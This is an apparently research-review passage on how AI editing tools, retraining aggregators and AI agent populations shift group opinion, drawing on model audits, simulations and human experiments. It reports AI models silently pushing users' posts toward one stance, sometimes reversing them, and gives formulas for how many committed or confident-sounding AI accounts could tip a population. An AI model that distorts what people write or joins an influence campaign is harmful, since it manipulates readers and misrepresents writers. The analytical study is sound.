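The factor is above 1 only if m(1 − λ) > λ, which is impossible once λ reaches 0.5. Light edits have the largest factors but move people less in total. At λ = 0.3, an AI with m = 0.99 shifts the average by 0.009, and one with m = 0.5 shifts it by 0.215. The formula also assumes that the AI edits every message by the same linear rule. If some people are more influential than others, the shift depends on the network as well.

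An AI that favors neither side still changes the group's beliefs. If two camps start at 0.2 and 0.8 and each hears only its own members, they end at about 0.26 and 0.74 when ν = 0.5, m = 0.9 and λ = 0.3. The camps move closer together, while the average stays at 0.5.

### What nine models did to people's posts

To measure such biases, Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine language models edit people's posts and arguments on 13 contested topics. A set of five classifiers scored each text from 0 to 1 before and after the edit. Google's Gemma 3 12B, the model they examined most closely, shifted posts in a consistent direction on each of the six topics in the Twitter collection. The shift was toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism.

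The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's stance, since a writer would probably reject them. These reversals were common on some topics. Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favor of it, and fewer than 1% of the posts in favor into posts against. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model tested, the figures were 19% and 1%. Another model rewrote a sarcastic post with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax as an earnest call for climate action. Some of these reversals may be scoring errors, because the classifiers put about 18% of human posts on feminism on the wrong side.

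A model's stated opinion on a topic is a poor predictor of how its edits will shift people's posts. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was only 0.41. On atheism, the models' stated opinions were favorable, but their edits shifted posts against it.

### From edits to a simulated network

These measurements don't show how the edited texts affect readers. To estimate the effect on a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on a real Twitter network of 81,306 users and about 1.8 million links. They based the editing rule on Gemma's measured edits, but they had to assume people's initial opinions, how strongly people stay anchored to them, and how they respond to what they read. In the main runs, 60% of users let the AI edit all their posts.

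In the simulation, the average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when people were almost evenly divided and the AI favored the smaller side. In the linear formula, a factor of 8.9 would require anchoring of about 0.1 or less. That limit need not hold in the simulation, because Gemma's edits are not linear and attention on Twitter is unequal. The ratio can also be high because the one-off bias is small, so a factor of 8.9 doesn't necessarily mean that opinions changed much.

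### One instruction in Grok's prompt

On X, users can click "Explain this post" to have the AI model Grok give context for what someone else wrote. The AI acts when Ana reads a post instead of when Ben writes it, but the equation is the same. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature by giving Grok its published instructions along with 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They asked about each post five times and got three claims per answer, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each claim supported.

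For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the post and only 4% opposed it. The difference between the two support rates, called the support bias, was 0.24 in the statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38.

They then removed each of the four guidelines in the instructions in turn. Only the one asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" significantly changed the bias. Adding it to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it the remaining bias was not statistically significant. A platform can therefore change an intermediary's bias for all its users by editing one sentence. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that this would still be legal in the European Union.

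The audit covers 2016 posts on one topic, and it measured Grok's output, not its effect on readers. Gemma's edits leaned the other way on abortion, so two AIs can also pull in opposite directions. Suppose one AI pulls Ben's post toward 0.8 when he writes it and another pulls it toward 0.2 when Ana reads it, both with m = 0.9. Together they act like one AI with m = 0.81 and a neutral point of 0.48. Their leans nearly cancel, but their combined pull, now toward the middle, is almost twice as strong as either AI's alone.

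### When the AI learns from the people it influences

So far, the AI's neutral point has stayed fixed. Acemoglu and colleagues instead study an "aggregator", an AI that keeps retraining on people's current opinions, in a group that follows the averaging rule without anchors. Their model uses four quantities:

- The training weights are the shares that different people's opinions have in the AI's data.
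- Reliance, β, is the weight a person gives to the AI's output. The other 1 − β goes to their usual sources.
- The updating speed is the share of its output that the AI replaces in each round with the current weighted average of people's opinions.
- The learning gap is the distance between the group's final consensus and the plain average of everyone's initial opinions, which is the best estimate if all were equally well informed.

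Ana, Ben and Cleo started at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 and settled at 0.4 because Ben sits in the middle of the network. The plain average of their starting values was 0.433, so their learning gap was 0.033. The table shows where they end up in the model if each gives the AI a weight of 0.2.

| The AI's training data | AI replaces 5% per round | AI replaces 95% per round |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 0.426 (gap 0.007) | 0.405 (gap 0.028) |
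| Only Ben | 0.241 (gap 0.192) | 0.370 (gap 0.063) |

If everyone relies on the AI to the same degree β, and the AI replaces a share s of its output each round, its first output has a weight of β/(β + s) in the final consensus, which is 80% for the slow AI here and 17% for the fast one. A slow aggregator therefore acts almost like a persistent agent whose position summarizes what people thought before they influenced each other. This helps if the summary represents everyone, but does great harm if it represents only Ben. The first output's weight does not shrink as the group grows, so even a large crowd is wise only if that first summary draws on many people.

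### Why fast updating is fragile

A developer can't know exactly how segregated a society is or who relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that offer "robust improvement", meaning that they reduce the learning gap at every level of segregation within a range and for every pattern of reliance. They prove that almost no training weights offer robust improvement if the AI updates faster than a threshold speed, but a whole range of them does if it updates more slowly.

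The proof concerns a majority and a minority whose members mostly listen to their own group. Suppose the majority makes up two thirds of the population, two people are 50 times as likely to be linked if they are in the same group, and the AI's training weights match the groups' sizes. Ideally, the majority's initial opinions would have a weight of 67% in the final consensus. Without an AI, their weight in the model is 80%, because the majority hears little from the minority. The table shows their weight if one group has a reliance of 0.5 and the other 0.1.

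| Share of output replaced per round | Minority relies on the AI more | Majority relies on the AI more |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 45% |
| 1% | 68% | 66% |

The fast AI widens the learning gap whether the minority or the majority relies on it more, but in opposite directions. When the minority relies on it more, minority members replace their own opinions with an average that the majority dominates, before many others have heard those opinions. When the majority relies on it more, the minority gains too much influence. Changing the training weights to fix one case would make the other worse. The slow AI avoids the problem because it mostly repeats its first summary.

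That advantage depends on the assumption that nobody learns anything new after the start. If the facts change, an AI that is slow to retrain will keep repeating an outdated summary. So the result supports keeping an AI from retraining on opinions it has just shaped, but not necessarily keeping it from learning about new events.

Adjusting the training data has limits too. In the same example, if both groups rely on the AI equally but the majority supplies more than 80% of the training weight, the learning gap is always larger than it would be without the AI. With the AI, the gap also grows as society becomes more segregated. Giving the minority more than half of the weight doesn't reliably solve this. When reliance on the AI is low, it helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. In a well-mixed society it overcorrects, and in a very segregated one the groups hear too little from each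 other to counteract the AI's bias.

### One AI for everyone or several local ones

Groups also know about different things. People in a hospital town may know most about the hospital, and people in a factory town about the factory. Acemoglu and colleagues compare one global aggregator with two local ones, each trained only on the group informed about its topic. Both groups can use both local aggregators, but each group relies more on the aggregator for its own topic than the other group does.

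In this model, local aggregators reduce the learning gap on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the global AI uses the same training weights for both. If it gives the hospital town 70% of the weight, that town also gets 70% of the weight on questions about the factory, which its residents know nothing about.

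The result partly follows from the model's definition of a local aggregator, which assumes that each one is already matched to the right group. On a disputed question, people often disagree about who is well informed, and a local aggregator trained on the wrong community would spread that community's errors. The case for local aggregators is therefore strongest for groups that clearly have firsthand knowledge, such as patients at one hospital or residents of one street.

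### Accurate predictions and recycled errors

An AI can also bring people's opinions closer together without favoring a side or summarizing what anyone says. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) studies a platform that predicts each person's opinion and shows them content that matches the prediction. People start each cycle with an opinion somewhere between their original one and the prediction, then talk to each other. The platform uses the resulting opinions to make its next predictions.

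Even perfectly accurate predictions reduce disagreement in this model. Each cycle of conversation brings people closer together, and the platform makes those closer opinions part of their next starting point, so their original opinions count for less. Suppose two camps start 0.6 apart in a large group where everyone hears everyone equally, with anchoring of 0.3. Conversation alone leaves them 0.18 apart. If the prediction makes up half of each new starting point, they end up 0.11 apart, and if it makes up 90%, 0.02 apart. The average opinion does not change, which Wu and colleagues prove for networks where everyone has equally many links and is equally open to influence. People approach full consensus only as their starting points come to depend entirely on the predictions.

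Predictions also let people influence strangers. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who views five products and buys a laptop. Another shopper who views the same five the next day may see a recommendation for that laptop. In the paper's model, a person who ignores all their friends can still move toward the group's opinion if the platform predicts their opinion from other people's.

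Errors can circulate in the same way. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model an AI that retrains on a public conversation containing its own earlier errors. In each round, people catch a share δ of the errors they hear, while sharing multiplies errors from other people by a factor α. People get a share μ of their information from the AI, and a filter removes a share κ of the AI's errors. All errors eventually die out if

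(1 − δ)·[α(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

With δ = 0.1, α = 1.3 and μ = 0.3, the left side is 1.09 without a filter, so errors grow. To stop that growth, a filter has to remove at least 33% of the AI's errors. Bos and Bosi conclude that more filtering is necessary as the AI's share rises, provided that errors would die out without any AI. But in that case their formula gives a minimum below zero, so no filter is necessary. When the minimum is above zero, sharing among people already multiplies errors faster than people catch them. Raising the AI's share to 50% then lowers the minimum from 33% to 8%, because sharing doesn't multiply what people get directly from the AI. By this formula, retraining makes the problem worse only where people's own sharing has already made it serious.

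The speed of retraining does not appear in Bos and Bosi's condition, although it determines whether robust improvement is possible in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Bos and Bosi study whether errors disappear, while Acemoglu and colleagues study whose opinions count in the final consensus. Bos and Bosi's retraining model also has no source of new errors. In a simpler version, where the AI makes the same error in every round, the error in society never disappears, but it levels off if people catch errors faster than sharing multiplies them.

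### If people discount or reject the AI's edits

These effects would all be smaller if people rejected edits that misrepresent them, or trusted AI-written text less. In the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, partial resistance reduces the shift less than proportionally. If 60% of people, spread evenly through the network, use the AI in the earlier example, the average shifts by 0.049 instead of 0.076. If everyone uses it but readers mentally undo half of every edit, the average shifts by 0.042, or 55% of the original shift. Without anchors, any resistance short of complete rejection only delays the group's move to the AI's neutral point.

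An AI's effect on opinion also depends on who avoids using it. When Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated people who use the AI less as their opinions move away from the middle, the average opinion moved further in the direction of the AI's bias. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a fast AI with proportionate training data became a source of distortion because reliance on it was uneven. A group that distrusts the AI may keep its own opinions while its influence on everyone else changes.

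People might instead discount whatever is far from their own views. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) adds this to the averaging rule by giving a recommendation less weight the further it is from a person's opinion. For low values of the recommendation, the group still has a single consensus as its equilibrium. Discounting by distance is also poorly suited to catching edits. If the weight follows a bell curve with a width of 0.25, a recommendation 0.8 away from Ana's opinion has less than 1% of its full weight. But an edit changes the opinion in Ben's post by only 0.04, so if Ana would have taken the original seriously, she will give the edited version almost as much weight.

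The evidence so far suggests that many writers accept AI-assisted text that distorts how readers see them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI, and 11,091 others read them. When writers used AI, readers saw them as more opinionated, more competent and more positive. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about the distortions. When the researchers trained the AI to avoid the distortions people objected to, people accepted its text less often.

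Another 8,798 readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found AI writing more persuasive when the AI distorted more. The original readers did not know which paragraphs involved AI, so their judgments can't show whether a label would make people more skeptical. Ana could correct for an edit only if she knew that an AI had changed Ben's post, in which direction, and by how much. Ben could show her both versions, but he may prefer to show only the one that makes him sound better.

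## Whether people and simulated populations update as the models assume

Every calculation so far relies on a rule for how people like Ana respond to what they see. In *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, Chacoma and Zanette (2015) complained that empirical ground for such rules was "largely missing", leaving the models little more than metaphors. Experiments with people now support several of the rules, each under narrow conditions. Researchers have also run many populations made only of language models, which cost far less to study than human groups but often follow different rules.

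### Averaging or Bayesian reasoning

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, compared averaging with Bayesian learning among 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at a selective university in Mexico City. Participants played in networks of seven. One bag held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and another held the reverse. The researchers picked a bag at random and gave each participant a private hint that was right with probability 5/7. Participants guessed which bag had been picked, saw their network neighbors' guesses, and guessed again, for six rounds on average.

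People in this game share only a yes-or-no guess, so the averaging rule becomes a rule of following the majority. The researchers call a set of people a clan if each member has more links inside the set than outside it. Once the members of a clan agree, each keeps seeing a majority for their shared guess and sticks with it, even if it is wrong. A Bayesian would work out which guesses carried new information and could abandon a wrong guess.

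| What a Bayesian would not do | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with a clan's wrong guess when the evidence should have changed it | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| React to a neighbor who sees nothing that they don't see themselves | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| Change a guess after they could have worked out what most of the hints were | 94.5% | 60.0% |

Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian learners, and that the rest followed the majority. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the students' share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 86%. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) corrects the paper's theorem on when it is best to copy a neighbor, but the correction doesn't affect the experimental results.

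The experiment supports the assumption that many people count the same information more than once. It gives less support to the result that one persistent agent wins over everybody. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all see each other, and each also sees an AI account that always says "yellow". If they share exact probabilities and average them, the account eventually brings all three to its position. If they share only a guess of "blue" or "yellow" and have already agreed on "blue", each sees two friends against one account, and nothing changes. The operator would need to show each of them at least three accounts to outvote the other two friends. So when people share only which side they are on, it takes a threshold number of accounts to change the view of a tight circle of friends, much as it does to change a convention.

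People may come closer to Bayesian reasoning when they see a summary of opinions instead of a network, perhaps partly because they don't have to work out who copied whom. *A Comment on "Learning from Aggregated Opinion"* describes three online experiments by Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths (2024). A Bayesian model predicted people's updates best overall, but simpler rules fitted a substantial percentage of participants better.

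### How firmly people hold their first opinion

People have no prior opinion about a bag of balls, so the experiment can't measure anchoring. The evidence on anchoring comes from tests of the Friedkin-Johnsen model. According to *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Friedkin and his colleague Francesco Bullo have emphasized that this is the only model of opinion change tested in a consistent series of experiments with people. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe it as validated for small and medium-sized groups.

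In the typical experiment, members of a small group wrote down their opinions on an issue, discussed it, and wrote down their opinions again. Each then divided 100 chips among the members, including themselves, to show how much each person had influenced their final opinion. The researchers set a member's anchoring higher the more chips that member kept, and used the chips given away to set the other influence weights. They then checked whether the model could reproduce the final opinions from the first ones.

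The anchoring values therefore rest on what people said about themselves after the discussion. Someone who didn't change their mind may infer that the others had little influence and keep more chips for that reason, which would make the model look better than it is. An alternative is to calculate anchoring from the opinions alone. Once Ana's opinion has settled, the Friedkin-Johnsen equation gives

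λ = (final opinion − what she hears) / (initial opinion − what she hears)

If she started at 0.9 and settled at 0.6, and the weighted average of what she hears is 0.5, her anchoring is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. But calculating that average requires knowing whom she listens to. If the true average is 0.4, her anchoring is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In the uniform group with w = 0.05, an agent moves people 13% of the way to its position if their anchoring is 0.25, and 7% if it is 0.4.

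These experiments support the assumption that people keep giving some weight to their initial opinions, at least in small groups and over a short discussion. They don't establish a single value of λ for all settings. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) notes that an anchor can represent the continuing effect of past influences on the group. If so, the same person might have a strong anchor on vaccines, after years of conversations and news, and almost none on a bridge that opened last week.

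Influence weights may also depend on how confident a source seems. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), 59 people answered general knowledge questions, saw another participant's estimate and confidence, and could then revise their answers. In a model based on these revisions, one very confident person can pull a group's opinion toward their own, and so can a large enough cluster of people who agree. An operator can make an AI agent sound certain in every post at no extra cost.

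### Whether people move away from views they dislike

Some explanations of polarization assume repulsion, meaning that people shift away from an opinion because it is far from their own or because they dislike the person who holds it. If repulsion were common, an operator could push a group toward one position by having obnoxious accounts argue for the other.

In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) tested whether large differences of opinion or dislike make people move away from another person's opinion. They controlled which opinions participants saw in one study and had participants exchange opinions in the other. Neither large differences nor dislike had that effect. Participants moved toward the other opinion, and the shift grew in proportion to the distance, as averaging with a fixed weight predicts. At a weight of 0.1, for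 example, a person moves by 0.02 toward someone 0.2 away and by 0.08 toward someone 0.8 away. The result also counts against the assumption in bounded-confidence models that people ignore opinions beyond a sharp cutoff. Two studies can't rule out repulsion in a bitter online argument, though, and Takács and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed.

Groups can still split without repulsion. *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence* proposes that people who talk mostly to like-minded others keep hearing new arguments for the side they already favor, and so become more extreme. A group experiment supported this. Averaging can't produce this result, because an average never lies outside the range of the opinions being averaged. An AI agent that supplies new arguments to people who already agree with it could therefore have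 effects that the equations in this report miss.

### Conventions in populations of language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, first posted in 2024 and published in 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested four language models, each in populations of 24 copies that played a naming game in random pairs. The agents chose from ten letters, gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and saw a record of their last five games. Although their instructions never mentioned a larger group, each population settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models. Populations of up to 200 agents also settled on a single letter.

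Populations settled on some letters much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start. When Llama 3.1 70B agents had to choose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in the first game and 56.3% by the third. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. This bias was enough to make populations settle on M, but tests of single agents without any history would not have revealed it.

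The bias also explains most of the range in critical mass, because a population is easier to tip away from its weaker letter than from its stronger one. Llama 3 70B needed only 2%, or one agent in a population of 48, while Llama 2 70B needed 67%, a majority. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter with no committed agents. The extremes aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three games and Ashery and colleagues used a different time limit for them. An operator can't infer much about people from these percentages, because the human tipping point found by Centola and colleagues concerned names of roughly equal appeal.

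### A tipping formula for conformity

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how preference and conformity combine. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control to cats and dogs. At each step, one agent saw a list of the positions of all the others and replied with the one it wanted to support. Let m be the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. The chance that the agent picks A closely follows

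P(A) = ½·{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The conformity β sets how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is the language model's built-in preference for A. With β = 2 and no preference (h = 0), an agent that sees 60% support for A (m = 0.2) picks A 69% of the time. With h = 0.2, it picks A 83% of the time, as if 10% of the listed agents had switched from B to A.

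Because agents exaggerate the majority they see, there is a threshold. Suppose a population supports B, and an operator adds z committed supporters of A for every ordinary agent. If m now counts the committed agents too, the population is at rest when

m = tanh[β(m + h)] + z(1 − m)

As z grows, the solution on B's side eventually disappears, and everyone moves to A. This happens at

z_c = β·{1 − tanh²[β(m_c + h)]} − 1

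where m_c is the value of m at which the solution disappears. For β = 2 and h = 0, m_c is −0.38 and z_c is 0.19, so 19 committed agents can tip 100 ordinary ones. The table converts z_c into a critical mass, as a share of the whole population.

| Built-in preference for A (h) | Critical mass at β = 2 | Critical mass at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% |
| 0 | 16% | 24% |
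| −0.1 | 22% | 30% |
| −0.2 | 28% | 36% |

Each 0.1 change in preference shifts the critical mass by about six percentage points, so the range that Ashery and colleagues found is much less surprising. In the simulations, the tipping points clustered around the formula's predictions.

A simulated population can also keep its new opinion after the committed agents leave. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B, the copies switched from supporting gender self-identification to supporting biological sex classification, and they kept that position after the 35 left. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had only a temporary effect. Lasting reversals of this kind were possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

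The prompt contributed a lot to this result. Agents saw only a list of other agents' positions. They weren't shown their own current opinion or any reasons, and they had no memory. In the terms of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the design set their anchoring to zero. The result shows how far a language model can conform when it has nothing else to go on, which may describe some automated systems well but describes Ana badly, since she remembers what she thought yesterday.

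### When ten percent hardly moves the average

An October 2026 study, *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026), seems to point the other way. Dhayalkar asked eight small language models how likely various claims were to be true, including popular myths such as goldfish having a three-second memory. Each model had already stated one probability and then saw another agent's. Dhayalkar turned the responses into an update rule for each model and used these rules to simulate 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. When 10% of the agents were committed to a probability of 0.95 on the true side, they moved the average by at most 0.15. But the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 100% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

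The outcome would have been very different if the agents had simply averaged their views with those of the agents they met. An agent that meets a committed agent in 10% of its exchanges, and moves halfway toward that agent's view each time, gives the committed agents a weight of w = 0.05. Over 30 rounds, this closes 79% of the gap between its view and theirs.

The simulated agents resisted because most of the language models drifted toward a preferred position on their own. This drift acts like a second persistent agent. If it moves a group 20% of the way toward the model's preferred position each round, while the committed agents move the group 5% of the way toward theirs, the group settles only a fifth of the way from the model's position to the committed agents'. For the two smallest models, the drift was so strong that starting opinions had practically no effect on the outcome, and populations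 became confident in false claims.

Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents fragment a population instead of winning it over, but the design makes that hard to judge. A run counted as consensus if the standard deviation of opinions was below 0.12. If the standard deviation includes the committed agents, a run with 10% of agents committed at 0.95 and everyone else at exactly 0.5 has a value of 0.135 and fails the test, even though all the ordinary agents agree. Committed agents could also do little to shift populations that were already heading for 0.95, and Dhayalkar did not test agents committed to a falsehood. The committed agents appeared only in simulations that used the fitted rules. Those rules predicted the next step better than averaging did in live groups of 12 agents, but these groups had no committed members.

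### Why the simulations disagree

The three simulations gave language models different things to do.

| Simulation | What an agent sees | What it must produce | Effect of committed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Its recent games and points | A name that matches | All switch, at 2% to 67% |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Everyone else's position | The opinion it wants to support | All switch, at a point set by β and h |
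| Dhayalkar | Its own probability and one other | A new probability | 10% move the average by at most 0.15 |

Agents that earn points for matching, or that see only what the majority chose, exaggerate that majority, which creates a tipping point. Agents asked a factual question have no reason to match, and they draw on what the language model learned about the subject in training. Preferences matter in all three cases, but they shift the tipping point in the first two and pull the average in the third.

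Wording also affected the outcome in Dhayalkar's simulations. Qwen2.5-3B populations ended at an average of 0.30 when agents phrased their messages assertively and 0.61 when they hedged, with everything else the same. An operator or platform could thus change the outcome by changing the agents' wording, without changing the number of agents.

Findings also differ on how much the network matters, but the studies varied different features of it. Dhayalkar varied the number and pattern of links and found that how well connected a network was explained almost none of the outcome. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, varied how often agents linked to others with the same opinion and found that the network mattered a good deal. Their agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. When like-minded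 agents mostly heard each other, separate camps could survive, as they do in the averaging model.

Cau and colleagues also built repulsion into their simulation. An agent that rejected an argument moved one step away from the other agent's opinion. People in the experiments by Takács and colleagues did not do this. Dhayalkar imposed no such rule, yet 5% to 24% of responses to a clearly different opinion moved away from it. Some of these shifts may reflect the language models' own drift. Polarization in simulated populations is therefore weak evidence that people would polarize under the same conditions.

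### Copies of 391 people

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether language models can stand in for people. In the experiment, 391 people in the UK rated their agreement with a statement, read three Reddit comments about it, and rated their agreement again. They did this for universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Six language models then simulated each participant, using the person's real starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores.

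On average, five of the six language models showed no reliable lean in either direction, but errors for individual participants were large, ranging from 0.64 points on a five-point scale for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. The simulated copies of participants changed their opinions more often than people did, though in smaller steps, and mostly gave too many neutral answers. Their rankings of which comments were convincing were almost unrelated to the participants' rankings.

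The simulated copies also reacted to wording that made little difference to people. Among Gemini's copies, support for universal basic income fell by 0.54 points when the statement they rated favored it, but by only 0.05 when the statement opposed it. Among the human participants, the drops were 0.43 and 0.36.

When the language models had to guess people's starting opinions from their demographics and personality, all six failed, and their final opinions were then wrong too. This is a serious problem for simulations with many rounds, because each round starts from the previous round's opinions. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting error simulation drift. If simulated people wrongly moved 3% of the remaining distance toward neutral in each round, the change would be too small to notice in a single round, but after 50 rounds they would have moved 78% of the way.

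Simulated people change their opinions too easily, which is the most important error when studying persistent agents. A persistent agent's effect depends heavily on how strongly people are anchored to their initial opinions, so a simulation in which this anchoring is somewhat too weak can make an influence campaign look several times as effective as it would be on real people.

### What carries over to people

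*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that operators can now steer a population's beliefs by design. The researchers simulated 200 Reddit users over 50 rounds and added 80 AI agents that argued against the majority. Opposition to capitalism rose by 33 percentage points and opposition to abortion by 12.5, while opposition to feminism barely changed. Adding only 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect. When the researchers removed the 80 agents after 30 rounds, opposition to abortion still ended 5.5 points higher than in runs without any agents.

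Language models played all 200 users. He and colleagues based the users' opinions and habits on real Reddit histories rather than inventing them, which made their opinions change somewhat more realistically. But the simulated public behaved implausibly even without any AI agents. Most users began by opposing Brexit, yet 81% ended with no clear position. This shift resembles the bias toward neutral answers that Pohl and colleagues found, and it makes the simulation a poor baseline for measuring persuasion.

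So the 33-point figure is weak evidence of what 80 accounts would do to 200 people. The results on the point at which agents begin to have an effect, and on how long it lasts after they leave, are similarly weak evidence. Lasting effects are especially doubtful, because people anchored to their initial opinions drift back toward them once the pressure stops.

Some of the qualitative findings are more credible because they agree with evidence from people or follow from assumptions that human experiments support. He and colleagues found that the effect grew with the share of users who saw the agents' posts. A single agent that everyone saw raised opposition from 10% to 43% in a group of 50. The size of that jump may be an artifact, but any model in which people give weight to what they see predicts its direction. A preference for one option will probably also change the critical mass among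 people, since payoffs do so in Centola and colleagues' model and in the experiments by Andreoni and colleagues. Findings about the biases of particular language models have no such support and apply only to populations of those models, such as networks where AI agents talk mainly to each other. Even there, newer or larger models may behave differently, since De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced language models follow the majority more closely.

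Simulations can also suggest what to test. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) ran 50,000 discussions between language models playing people. They present their results only as hypotheses. One is that a neutral AI assistant influences a group more when the group's members are alike, perhaps because the assistant interrupts their agreement with each other. Testing this would require groups of real people, some with an assistant and some without. To apply a simulation's numerical estimates to real people, researchers would first have to show that simulated people who start with real opinions match real people at each step, and that the match holds for more than one round.

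## What happened when AI agents joined human groups in experiments

Researchers have put AI agents into groups of real people and compared those groups with groups that had no agents. The agents often changed what a group did. It is harder to tell whether they changed what its members believed, because most of the experiments did not measure beliefs.

### Bots that sometimes choose at random

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether very simple bots could help people coordinate. They ran 230 games with 4,000 people. In each game, 20 players formed a network and each picked green, orange or purple. The group won once no two linked players had the same color. Players saw only their neighbors' colors, could change their own at any time, and earned more the sooner the group finished. If the group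 hadn't finished after five minutes, the game ended and nobody got a bonus.

Players easily got stuck. Suppose Ana and Ben are linked and both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbor. Whatever color Ana picks, she will match one of her neighbors, so she gains nothing by changing, and neither does Ben. The group can finish only if someone changes color without benefiting, which may move the clash to a part of the network where somebody can resolve it.

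In most of the games, three bots replaced three players without the other players knowing. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot checked which color was rarest among its neighbors and switched to it. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a color at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put the bots in the best-connected positions, the least-connected positions or random ones, which made nine combinations of position and randomness. The table shows results for the best-connected positions, taken from the supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*.

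| Who held the three best-connected positions | Games solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| People (no bots in the game) | 20 of 30 | 232 seconds |
| Bots that never chose at random | 12 of 20 | 171 seconds |
| Bots that chose at random 10% of the time | 17 of 20 | 103 seconds |
| Bots that chose at random 30% of the time | 10 of 20 | 298 seconds |
| Fixed colors that fitted a solution | 18 of 20 | 133 seconds |

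Only one of the nine combinations, well-connected bots with 10% randomness, made groups reliably faster than people alone. The evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The p-value was 0.015, and nine independent comparisons would produce at least one that low by chance about one time in eight. The p-value fell to 0.005 when the analysis adjusted for how hard each network was to color.

A little randomness helped because it broke deadlocks. Bots that never chose at random reduced the number of clashes but made deadlocks last longer, and the people around them experimented less. Bots with 10% randomness shortened even deadlocks between people who had no link to a bot, because the bots' neighbors also changed how they played. Bots with 30% randomness unsettled the whole network. The more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied people were with their neighbors.

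The fixed colors in the last row act as persistent agents. The researchers worked out a solution in advance and fixed three players' colors to match it, and these groups did about as well as groups with the best bots. If the three colors had been fixed at random, 62% of such networks would have had no solution. The slightly random bots helped without anyone knowing a solution in advance.

In 20 further games, with 340 people, labels showed players which of their neighbors were bots. These games typically took 153 seconds, compared with 103 without labels. The difference was not statistically significant, but 20 games could easily be too few to detect a real slowdown.

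### When more agents stop helping

Bots can also influence a group by changing who interacts with whom. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) studied 1,024 people in 64 networks who played a public-goods game, in which everyone gains if people contribute but each person does better by holding back. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in people's choice of partners.

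In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) use theory and simulations, without human participants, to work out how many agents a group should have. Ordinary members of their networks either cooperate or don't, and imitate neighbors who earn more. The agents follow a fixed rule, such as rewarding neighbors who cooperate and punishing those who don't. In one example, the researchers' formula gives a long-run cooperation rate of 42% without agents and about 78% when 40% of the members are agents. With a larger share of agents, cooperation declines, because the agents keep cooperators apart and stop them from spreading their behavior. The result depends on how the simulated members imitate each other, so the best share for people could be quite different. But it is a reason for experiments to test several shares of agents instead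 of only comparing groups with and without them.

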